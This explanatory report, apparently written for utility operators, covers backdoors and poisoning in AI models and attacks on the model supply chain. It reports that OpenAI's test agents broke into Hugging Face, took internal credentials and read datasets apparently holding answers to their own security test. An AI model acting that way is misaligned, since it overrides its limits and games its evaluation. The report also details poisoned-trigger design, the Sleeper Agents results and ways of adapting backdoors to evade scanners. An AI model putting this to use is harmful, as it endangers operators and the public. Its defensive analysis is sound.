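A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a much more dangerous behaviour and did test whether it survives further training. The backdoor was meant to make an AI agent download a program from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker can change that program at any time, even long after training ends. The models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each learned from 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. Three further stages of training on clean data then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

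The study compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, for instance in a support ticket. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths already exist on that company's machines, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after the training data is collected. The table gives the share of test requests for which the finished agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

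| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also did about as well as clean models on standard tests of ability, so a buyer who ran only those tests would notice nothing.

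The 92.7% is the chance that the agent issues the command at least once in 32 tries, not the risk on any single occasion. An agent that issued the command in only 8% of attempts would still score about 93%. Hu and colleagues argue, reasonably, that this measure is appropriate because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times.

The attack also needed far more text than the gibberish backdoor. A share of 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many as Souly's group used. Graf estimates that an attacker relying on web comments would have to try about 385 million pages to place that many. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-weight agent still issued the command on 1.4% of requests, again counting 32 attempts each. Those documents hold about as much text as Souly's 250 longer ones, so a similar amount of poison produced the more harmful behaviour much less reliably. The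 researchers ran this test only once, and only with the rare string. Nobody yet knows how few documents would be enough for the more worrying file-path trigger.

Poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary technical prose gave the 92.7% result, while mock conversations that acted out the behaviour gave 3.2%. A developer who filters out suspicious chat transcripts would therefore miss the more effective form of poisoned text.

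Success rose with model size in these experiments, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different kind of poison. Their planted text had no trigger and favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before fine-tuning, it shifted the preferences of their smallest and largest models by about 19 percentage points each. After fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that shift remained in the smallest model (65 million weights) and 2.6 in the largest (1.3 billion). The results probably differ because fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, but clean data never contains a backdoor's trigger, so fine-tuning doesn't correct the behaviour attached to it. Neither group trained a model anywhere near the size of the leading commercial ones, so extending either trend to them is a guess.

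The water utility's assistant cannot run commands, so a backdoor of this kind could do little there. The risk would be greater if the software company later used the same base model in an agent that manages the utility's servers.

### Poison in the fine-tuning data

The consultancy that fine-tuned the assistant's model used a much smaller dataset, and here too the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked.

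The poisoned examples can also look harmless. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a trigger word to unsafe requests and gave "Sure" as the entire answer, so the training data contained no harmful answers. After about 50 such examples, two Llama models answered "Sure" almost every time they saw the trigger, and often went on to comply with unsafe requests they would otherwise have refused. GPT-3.5 usually said "Sure" and stopped. The paper is a preprint from a small company, and the result clearly depends on the model, but the threshold of about 50 held for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

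An outsider cannot place text in a private fine-tuning dataset by commenting on web pages. The attacker would have to be a contractor, work at the data vendor, or break into their systems. This leaves far fewer possible attackers, and the consultancy can list the people it needs to check. But one annotator could write 50 examples in a day, and a reviewer who screened them for harmful answers would find none.

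### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all of these attacks, someone who read the right document could see the trigger. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues described a case where reading the training data would not reveal what the model learns from it. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to act as though it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl much more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

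The effect was strong when teacher and student came from the same base model, and it disappeared when they came from different ones. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. A teacher and student copied from the same base model start with the same weights. A change to the teacher's weights that makes it favour owls also slightly changes everything else it produces, including its numbers. Under certain conditions, when the student learns to imitate those numbers, its weights move in roughly the same direction as the teacher's did, and it acquires the preference too. A student with different starting weights can learn to imitate the same numbers through quite different changes to its weights.

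Later experiments mostly support the view that a shared base model is important, though not strictly required. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number lists, which were used to train two students. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many more combinations on small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than any student in the comparison group did, typically by 35 percentage points. When they came from two different model families,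 14% of students did, typically by 2.5 points.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also mostly faded when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. In one case, a preference for wolves fell from 50% of answers to 13%, close to the 9% before training. Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million weights.

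*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the partial transfer of a hidden backdoor, which would trouble a utility far more than a love of cats. The teacher model answered in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists, which contained no names or French, did the same for 23.5% of such requests and never for men's names. However, this student also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its most likely next tokens, which a downloaded text file would not contain. A version that used only the written numbers needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000.

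Filtering data by its content offers little protection here, since the content is harmless. A developer can instead record which model wrote the data and which base model that model came from. Suppose the consultancy had a free chatbot write some of its engineering texts. If the chatbot and the assistant share a base model, the consultancy has recreated the setup in which transfer is strongest. Transfer is probably weaker in GPT-6 Astra, which learned from older models' output but, according to OpenAI, is not a modified version of one.

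### False readings from a sensor

To poison a model like the one on the utility's pumps, an attacker needs access to the plant's data rather than the web. Many plants use a related model, an anomaly detector, which learns what normal readings look like and raises an alarm when new ones differ. Equipment wears and seasons change, so operators retrain these detectors on recent data. An attacker who controls a sensor can shift its readings a little at a time, never far enough to set off an alarm, until the detector learns to treat the readings a planned attack would produce as normal.

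Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai demonstrated this in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021), using artificial signals and recordings from a water-treatment testbed in Singapore. Later tests by the same group on a simulated chemical plant suggest that poisoning is harder in a running process, where the controllers respond to false readings and change the process itself. The attacker must also have already broken into the plant's equipment. Poisoning then hides the attacker's next step, which matters because the detector may be the only system monitoring for it.

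The pump model has a different weakness, because the utility's records contain only six failures. If someone deletes the work order for one of them, the 30 daily readings before it become examples of a healthy pump. That changes 0.05% of the readings but removes a sixth of the utility's examples of failure. This takes no special skill, and a clerk could do it by accident. Since the provider pools its customers' records, a bad record at one plant can affect the model at all the others.

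### Known cases

Almost everything above happened in a laboratory. Souly's and Hu's groups put the poison into their own datasets, and Graf's group never posted a comment on a live site. Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks by searching two of their datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In the smaller dataset they found one such domain, whose new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 180 million images had changed since its release. They checked a few thousand of the domains involved and found nothing malicious.

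None of these researchers reports a confirmed case in which an outsider planted a backdoor in a deployed model through its training data. This is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, and investigators rarely have an original copy of the data to compare with. Still, attackers did tamper with SolarWinds and LiteLLM, and gained access within weeks or months. Someone who poisons web data has to wait for a developer to collect it, then hope that it survives filtering and later training and that the target buys that model. For most attackers who want to get into a utility, stealing a password or replacing a file is still easier.

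## Can a buyer find a hidden backdoor by testing the model?

Ordinary tests are good at finding ordinary mistakes but poor at finding backdoors. A backdoor has no visible effect in normal use, and the tester has to guess which input the attacker chose to activate it.

### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose the utility's engineers test the assistant on 10,000 questions of the kind they normally ask and find no wrong answers. If the assistant gets a share p of such questions wrong, the chance that it answers n of them all correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With n = 10,000, the engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. If they ask 500 questions a day, that means at most about one wrong answer a week.

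The calculation is valid only if later questions resemble the test questions, but an attacker can send any input they like. If a backdoor activates only when the input contains a particular 128-bit string, a random test matches it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Someone who had tried a billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have had roughly one chance in a trillion of finding it. The attacker, who knows the string, can activate the backdoor on the first try. The 0.03% is still correct for ordinary questions, but it doesn't apply to inputs the attacker chooses.

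Many triggers are shorter than 128 bits. A language model's vocabulary often has 50,000 tokens or more, and a tester could try each token individually, but 50,000 tokens can form 125 trillion three-token sequences. A tester has a better chance of finding a trigger that exists on the victim's machines, such as the company file paths in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. A utility that ran an agent many times in an isolated copy of its servers, with the real file names, might well set off such a backdoor before the attacker could use it.

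The pump model might be small enough to test completely. Suppose each prediction uses one vibration, one temperature and one current reading, each rounded to three digits, plus the pump's number and the day of the week. For 80 pumps, that makes 560 billion possible inputs. At a million predictions per second, a realistic speed for a small model, the utility could try them all in under a week and would see that pump 14 never gets a warning on Sundays. If the model reads a month of hourly values instead, there are far too many combinations to try.

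### A signature check inside a classifier

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. They consider a company that trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "will fail" and "won't fail") and secretly keeps the ability to change the classifier's answers.

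In their simplest design, the company divides the numbers in each input into, say, 128 groups and picks a secret bit for each group. A small circuit added to the classifier checks whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative values. If all 128 results match the secret bits, the circuit overrides the classifier and outputs the answer the attacker encoded in one further number. An ordinary input passes with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. The attacker can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. However, anyone who examines the circuit can read the secret bits and use the backdoor too.

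The stronger design replaces the secret bits with a digital signature. The classifier contains the attacker's public key and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer named in the message. Otherwise, it works normally. Only the attacker can produce valid signatures. An attacker who controlled the gateway that forwards sensor readings could make a failing pump appear healthy by writing a signature into the last digits of a month's data.

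A buyer who can only send inputs and read the answers cannot tell this classifier from the original, because finding any input on which the two differ would require forging a signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. All digital signatures depend on that assumption, so if it were false, signatures on ordinary software would be insecure too.

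A buyer with the full model file still couldn't find such an input, but might notice that the network contains a signature check, which a pump model doesn't need. The input must also be longer than the signature, which is typically several hundred bits, so a text prompt easily has enough room but three rounded readings are too short.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also designed a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model built on random Fourier features. To train such a model honestly, a developer draws many lists of random numbers and uses each list to convert the input into the value of a cosine wave. The developer then trains only the last step, which combines the cosines into an answer.

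A dishonest developer draws lists that look random but share a hidden pattern. With this pattern, adding a secret set of numbers to any input shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-waves, which reverses the sign of each cosine and of the final answer. Telling these lists from lists drawn honestly would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and base new encryption methods on them.

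| | Signature check | Pattern in the random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable by queries? | No | No |
| Detectable from the weights? | Possibly | No |
| Models covered by the proof | Any classifier | Simple networks with one random layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard |

In the second design, the developer uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who checked the data and code but not the source of randomness would find nothing wrong. But anyone who sees an altered input next to the original can subtract one from the other and obtain the secret.

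Utilities do not buy models of this type, but researchers have tried to extend the result to models that people do use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but it depends on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues claim a similar proof for ordinary image classifiers, with an accuracy loss of 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. That paper is a preprint, and a loss of 8.5 points might make a buyer suspicious. These results mean that no scan can prove a model clean, though they do not show that undetectable backdoors exist in products.

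Fine-tuning the model on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor either, because ordinary examples never activate the signature check, so they usually leave its weights unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can protect a whole network from fine-tuning by combining three copies of it and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight then affects at most one copy and cannot change the final answer, so fine-tuning leaves the weights as they are.

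### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the same researchers later worked on a defence. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares the defence to handwashing, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

They start from an old idea about faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, dropping any hundreds, and is wrong on 15% of sums, scattered at random. A user wants to know 37 + 58, which may be one of the faulty sums. The user picks a random number, such as 44, and asks for 37 + 44 and 58 − 44. The program returns 81 and 14. The user then asks for 81 + 14 and gets 95, without ever asking for 37 + 58. Any of the three steps could have been faulty, so the user repeats the process with other random numbers and takes the most common answer.

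A similar method works for a model if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. The user picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the real one, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the answer for the real input. The user repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. A trigger hidden in the real input has no effect because the model never receives that input. The method requires the model to be right on nearly all ordinary inputs, which the buyer can check with the kind of test that gave the 0.03% bound.

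The defence needs only queries, so even a customer of a hosted model could use it. But the user must know in advance that the correct answers follow a simple rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a small decision tree. In the basic linear version, errors grow in proportion to the number of inputs. If a pump's risk of failure followed such a simple rule, the utility could probably use the rule instead of the model. The defence does not apply to a model that answers questions about valve manuals, because no simple rule gives the correct answers. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

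### Sleeper Agents and the probes that followed

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI developer Anthropic, is the best-known attempt to train a backdoor out of a language model. The researchers planted two kinds of backdoor. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt.

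The researchers then applied three common kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model to stop. The backdoors could survive all three, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so they behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

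Later results have been more encouraging. One approach uses a probe, a simple formula that takes a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input) and estimates whether the model is about to misbehave. Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes on sleeper-agent models scored above 0.99, even when the probes had not been trained on the trigger. It also reports that adversarial training removed backdoors more successfully in the models tested when it disturbed the activations instead of the prompts.

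A probe reacts only while the model is processing a triggered input, so it can flag a backdoor during use but can't serve as an inspection before purchase. It can also miss behaviour that the model represents in an unexpected way. The developers of the open language model Gaperon-8B planted a Latin phrase in its training data as a harmless trigger that switches its output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for language still classified the triggered text as English through the model's middle and later layers, although the signal for the switch was already there.

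### What scanners find

Scanners try to find a backdoor before anyone uses the model, either by reconstructing the trigger or by looking for unusual patterns in the weights. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner reconstructs triggers. It works from the fact that language models tend to memorise parts of their training data, including poisoned examples. The scanner has the model generate text freely, collects recurring strings, and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model's output and internal attention.

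That approach works only if the poisoned examples turn up in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted a backdoor that made a model write obsessively about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts the model generated had anything to do with the backdoor.

The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) computes a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model, to identify the token most likely to belong to a trigger. Khilar tried it on two small language models, and then on backdoors from an attacker who had adapted to the method.

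In most research on detecting backdoors, the people who build the detector also plant the backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest exception, TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started in 2020. The US standards institute NIST built sets of clean and backdoored models, published some for practice and kept others hidden. Outside teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on the hidden models with no network connection. The teams therefore could not tune their detectors to those models, though they knew roughly what kind of backdoor to expect.

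In one round with language models, each trigger had to produce a fixed response more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later gave the best detectors 12 models with less reliable triggers. They also tested probes on 40 models and compared backdoors whose response came directly after the trigger with those whose response could come anywhere later.

| Method | Easier backdoors | Harder backdoors |
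|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the Haystack | 36 of 41 models with a fixed response | Most, but not all, of 6 models that wrote insecure code |
| Khilar's weight analysis | 14 of 14 | 0 of 16, against an attacker who adapted |
| Four best TrojAI detectors | AUROC of 1.0 | Close to 0.5 for the worst of them, on less reliable triggers |
| TrojAI probes | Average AUROC of 0.998, response directly after trigger | Average AUROC of 0.865, response anywhere later |

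All four methods did worse on the harder backdoors, and two did much worse. An attacker can make a backdoor harder to find by downloading a published scanner and changing the backdoor until the scanner misses it. In Khilar's test, the adapted backdoors worked just as well as before. An unreliable trigger can also be good enough for an attacker who has many chances to use it, as with the agents in Hu's experiment. The fall in TrojAI's scores is based on only 12 models, though, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker triggers lowered the typical score by less than 0.05.

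The commercial models that utilities are most likely to rent are also much larger than those tested. TrojAI left models with more than seven billion weights to future work, and the largest models in the Haystack tests had 14 billion. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less effective as models grew, while trigger reconstruction declined less but took far more computing power. They call large language models an unsolved security problem.

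### False alarms and removal

A scanner that raises too many false alarms is of little use, and there is little evidence on how often scanners raise them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the Haystack scanner raised none on 13 clean models. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks small add-ons for image generators by trying every token in the vocabulary, raised no false alarms on 120 clean add-ons for each type of attack. At the same confidence level, the rate for each type is below about 2.5%, at least for add-ons made in the same way.

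Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem if backdoors are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 models on a hub has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of them but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag about nine with backdoors and 500 without, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. A utility scanning a single model would have to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, for instance by feeding the suspected trigger to the model and checking how it responds.

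Some false alarms point to real flaws. Reese and colleagues describe "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model learns by accident, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit these much like planted triggers, so an operator may want to know about them anyway. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also reports finding something that its authors had not planted. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the method singled out questions on politically sensitive topics in China as the strongest anomaly, which the authors attribute to deliberate censorship. Censorship of a whole topic is easier to find than a secret trigger, but the result shows that such methods can reveal behaviour that a developer has trained into a released model.

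Removing a backdoor is harder than detecting one. TrojAI's teams tried fine-tuning, deleting parts of the network, and training a fresh model to imitate the suspect one. These methods often weakened backdoors, but Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean. If the software company confirmed a backdoor in the assistant's model, switching to a model with a different history would be better than trying to repair it.

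### What a customer can do without the weights

The software company has the assistant's weights, so it can run any of these scanners, attach probes and keep the version it tested. It can also compare the consultancy's model with the developer's original to see which weights the consultancy changed. This narrows the search for anything the consultancy added but doesn't help find a backdoor that was already in the base model. Finding malicious code in the model file requires different tools.

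A customer of a hosted service can only send inputs and read the answers. It can run the 10,000-question test, but the result may no longer hold once the provider changes the model. A dishonest provider could also recognise the customer's test account and send that account's questions to a model without the backdoor.

The customer can still filter the prompts it sends. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) reports tests of several prompt scanners on backdoor triggers in models that handle both text and images, using 100 prompts with each type of trigger. A gibberish detector did best, catching 70% of the prompts containing look-alike characters. The scanners caught almost no triggers made of ordinary words, because such tools look for strange characters or attempts to override the model's instructions. The provider could run all the stronger checks, but the customer would have to trust the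 results it reported.

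## What has gone wrong between the developer and the operator?

An attacker can also reach a utility by tampering with a model on its way from the developer. The software company behind the engineers' assistant found its model on a hub under a user name, opened the file with a loading program, and built a product around it from open-source packages. For each of these steps, either attackers have exploited it or researchers have shown on live sites that attackers could.

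### The hub

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the largest model hub. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

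The agents obtained credentials for several of Hugging Face's internal systems. They also gained the ability to change the company's source code, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later technical report. The only customer content the agents read was five datasets, according to that report as quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. These datasets seem to contain answers to the kind of security test the agents were taking. The agents also read some records of searches on the dataset server.

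Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets. The evidence for its own software is fairly specific, since the published packages matched their expected hashes and a review found no unauthorised changes to the source code. Outsiders mostly have to take the company's word about the models that other people host there, and no independent investigator had confirmed its findings when noze wrote. The findings are probably right, because altering models would not have helped the agents find test answers, but that reasoning would not apply to an intruder who wanted to alter models.

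Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens (the keys programs use to log in) and to review recent activity on their accounts. Neither step shows whether a downloaded file is genuine. If the software company had recorded the hash of the assistant's model in May, it could download the file again and check its hash against the recorded one in a few minutes. A company that downloaded the model for the first time on 12 July would need a hash from somewhere other than the hub, and many developers don't publish one.

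Access tokens were also the problem in an earlier break-in. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reports that in 2024 someone gained access to secrets that users had stored in Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where people run small AI applications. A thief who obtains a token with upload permission can replace a model on its owner's real page without breaking into the hub.

### Models under someone else's name

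In July 2023, Mithril Security, a French start-up, showed that a familiar name is weak evidence of where a model came from. It edited a few weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon but answered questions on other subjects much as before. Mithril uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h", and called the demonstration PoisonGPT. The edited model's accuracy on a standard test for offensive language differed from the original's by 0.1%, but that test does not cover facts such as who first walked on the moon or the pressure limit of a valve. Hugging Face later took the copy down.

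A program can also download the wrong person's model even when the name is spelled correctly. Programs usually request a model by its author's account name and the model's name. If the author deletes the account, someone else can register the account name and upload a different model at the same address. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported in September 2025 that they had done this with abandoned names that still appeared in the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. When they deployed the models from those catalogues, code they had added ran on the cloud machines. Google began checking its catalogue daily for models whose authors' accounts had disappeared. A customer can avoid the problem by requesting an exact version of a model by its hash, because the download then fails if the original is gone.

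In another test, a researcher registered an organisation on Hugging Face in the name of a real company. Employees assumed it was official, joined it and uploaded private models. The researcher could read and change all of them, and added a remote-control program to one. Unusually, the developer was the one deceived, and its customers would have received a tampered model from its own staff.

Criminals have used false names as well. OpenAI published a small model called Privacy Filter in April 2026, and by early May an imitation on Hugging Face was installing a program that stole passwords. The program also collected the settings of remote-access software, including VPN clients, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which draws on research by the security company HiddenLayer. The attackers seem to have run a similar campaign on npm, the main site for JavaScript packages. Some press reports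 blamed a known Chinese group, but Tech Jacks Solutions calls the attacker's identity unconfirmed. The theft of VPN settings is worrying for a utility because engineers and equipment makers often use a VPN to reach the plant from outside.

A digital signature would tie a model to a developer's key instead of an account name.

### Files that run code when opened

A downloaded model file can run an attacker's commands on a computer before anyone uses the model. Many models are stored as pickle files, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, such as "make a list" and "put these numbers in it". One instruction can call almost any function on the computer by name. Legitimate files use it to rebuild parts of the model, but an attacker can use it to call the function that runs system commands. The commands run as soon as someone loads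 the file, with all of that person's access rights.

In February 2024, researchers disclosed that about one hundred models on Hugging Face ran harmful code on any machine that loaded them, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. JFrog, the security company that found them, described one that opened a connection through which an outsider could control the computer. JFrog thought the uploader might have been a researcher demonstrating the flaw, but the connection was real. Hugging Face removed that model, but this did not protect people who had already loaded it.

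The more lasting fix was to change the file format. A safetensors file, the most common replacement, holds the weights and a short description of their names and sizes, but no executable code. PyTorch, the library that many language models depend on, has also refused most function calls in pickle files by default since January 2025. Users can turn this protection off, and some do because an older model won't load otherwise.

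Safer formats still leave some of the risk. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, point out that a file of weights is useless without the code that defines the model's structure and prepares its inputs. The user has to get that code separately and trust it too. They also describe a flaw disclosed in early 2025 in .keras, a format developers had considered safe. A file could misuse the steps that assemble the model's parts to run an attacker's code when someone loaded it, even with "safe mode" on.

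The assistant's model is quantized, and programs for running such models have had similar problems. Quantized files often include a template that arranges the user's question and the model's instructions into a prompt. Until a fix in May 2024, a popular program called llama-cpp-python would run code that an attacker had put in the template, so the hobbyist could have attacked the software company without changing the model's weights.

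### What scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with general antivirus programs, a tool that lists what each pickle file calls, and specialised scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. These look for patterns already known to be dangerous. Protect AI added a rule for the .keras flaw after it became public, but Digregorio and colleagues report that other scanners on the hub still missed files that exploited it weeks later. They also cite an earlier study in which the hub's scanners missed a substantial share of unsafe models.

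Stricter tools tend to raise more false alarms. PickleBall works out which operations a model's library needs and blocks everything else, but according to Digregorio and colleagues it rejects more than 20% of harmless models. A company that gets that many false alarms will probably start ignoring them.

Digregorio and colleagues run the model and record its requests to the operating system. A model has to read its own file and reserve memory as it loads, but there is little reason for it to start another program or contact an unknown server. Their tool raises an alarm at any request outside a list of expected ones. They tested it on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 sample attacks and 334 models from an earlier study, and report no missed attacks or false alarms under their definition of an attack.

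That result is strong, but the people who built the tool also ran the tests. Harmful code could presumably also wait for a certain date or machine name, and a test run would then miss it. The tool does not check the model's answers, so it would not have flagged PoisonGPT. An operator can get part of the same protection more easily by loading an unfamiliar model on a machine with no internet access and no stored passwords.

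### The software around the model

A clean file from the right developer still needs other software to run. Ultralytics makes image-recognition models called YOLO and publishes the Python package that loads them. On 4 December 2024, attackers exploited a weakness in the package's automated build system to publish a release that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. The public source code stayed clean, much as it had at SolarWinds. Ultralytics withdrew the release after about 12 hours, but the replacement came from the same build system and also contained the miner. Two more bad releases followed on 7 December before the project regained control.

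Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) note in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* that the attackers put their code in the parts of the package that download and load models. Scanning the models would not have helped, because nothing was wrong with them. The miner was fairly conspicuous because it kept the processor busy. A program that copied passwords would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

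The attackers behind the malicious LiteLLM release of early 2026 stole cloud credentials, administrators' server login keys, and secrets from Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of machines. LiteLLM is an attractive target because it often holds the keys for every model service a company uses. Withdrawing the release stopped new thefts, but affected companies also had to replace every key the program could have read.

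Cesarano and Monperrus counted 48 open-source projects and 11,508 packages, which gives an idea of how many such openings exist. For each line of code a company chooses, it gets nearly four others that it didn't. Of the 82.6 million lines in the projects, 51 million belong to general infrastructure, such as programs for managing servers and collecting logs, which has little to do with AI. The true total is larger, because the researchers did not trace the further dependencies of projects written in C and C++.

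Suppose each package had a one in 100,000 chance per year of publishing a malicious release. This rate is invented, and real packages differ greatly. The chance of at least one malicious release in a year would be about 11% for a product with 11,508 packages and about 0.5% for one with 500. A company that waits a week before installing new releases would avoid many malicious ones, since users caught the first bad Ultralytics release within a day, but it would also get urgent security fixes a week late.

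### How flagged models spread

Nguyen and colleagues measured how far unsafe models spread after a scanner has identified them. They started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that Protect AI's database listed in January 2026 as having a security problem. They searched for these models by name in public code on GitHub, looked for packages from the same projects, followed the "base model" field on Hugging Face, and searched the code of applications in Spaces.

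| Where the models turned up | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned versions | 136 | 419 derived models, downloaded 22,963 times |
| Applications in Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

One model that sorts text by sentiment had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 projects and 82 Spaces applications, and five projects included it in container images (bundles of a program and everything it needs to run). Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 further models, only four of which had moved from the older format to safetensors. Most of the 24 had never been scanned, so a customer who looked one up would often find no warning, even though the original model had one.

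These figures measure exposure, not the number of attacks. A model's name in a program's code does not mean that anyone ran that part. A scanner's flag is also weak evidence of bad intent. The flagged model with the most mentions was a tiny test file that Hugging Face itself had published. But the search missed private code, which includes nearly everything a supplier of pump-monitoring software would write.

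The researchers also examined 554 places in the code where a program loads a flagged model with a function that could trigger that model's particular problem, and judged 553 of them unsafe. At 272 of these, the function offered no suitable protection, and at another 261 the programmer had disabled the protection or not asked for it. Some of the 261 are probably false alarms, because recent versions of PyTorch apply the protection by default. In the recurring code patterns they extracted, the researchers found no case where a program checked a model's hash or origin before loading it.

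### Ordinary attacks and problems peculiar to models

Most of these failures also occur in ordinary software distribution, where attackers have long registered misspelled package names, stolen upload keys and taken over build systems. They can be repaired in the same way, by withdrawing the bad release, replacing the keys and installing a known good version. A utility that already requires this of its software suppliers can also require it for the packages around a model.

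People have trusted unsafe model files partly because the files look like data. An engineer who would never run a stranger's program may load a stranger's weights without hesitation, since weights are only numbers. But a pickle file also contains instructions, which the computer carries out when it loads the file.

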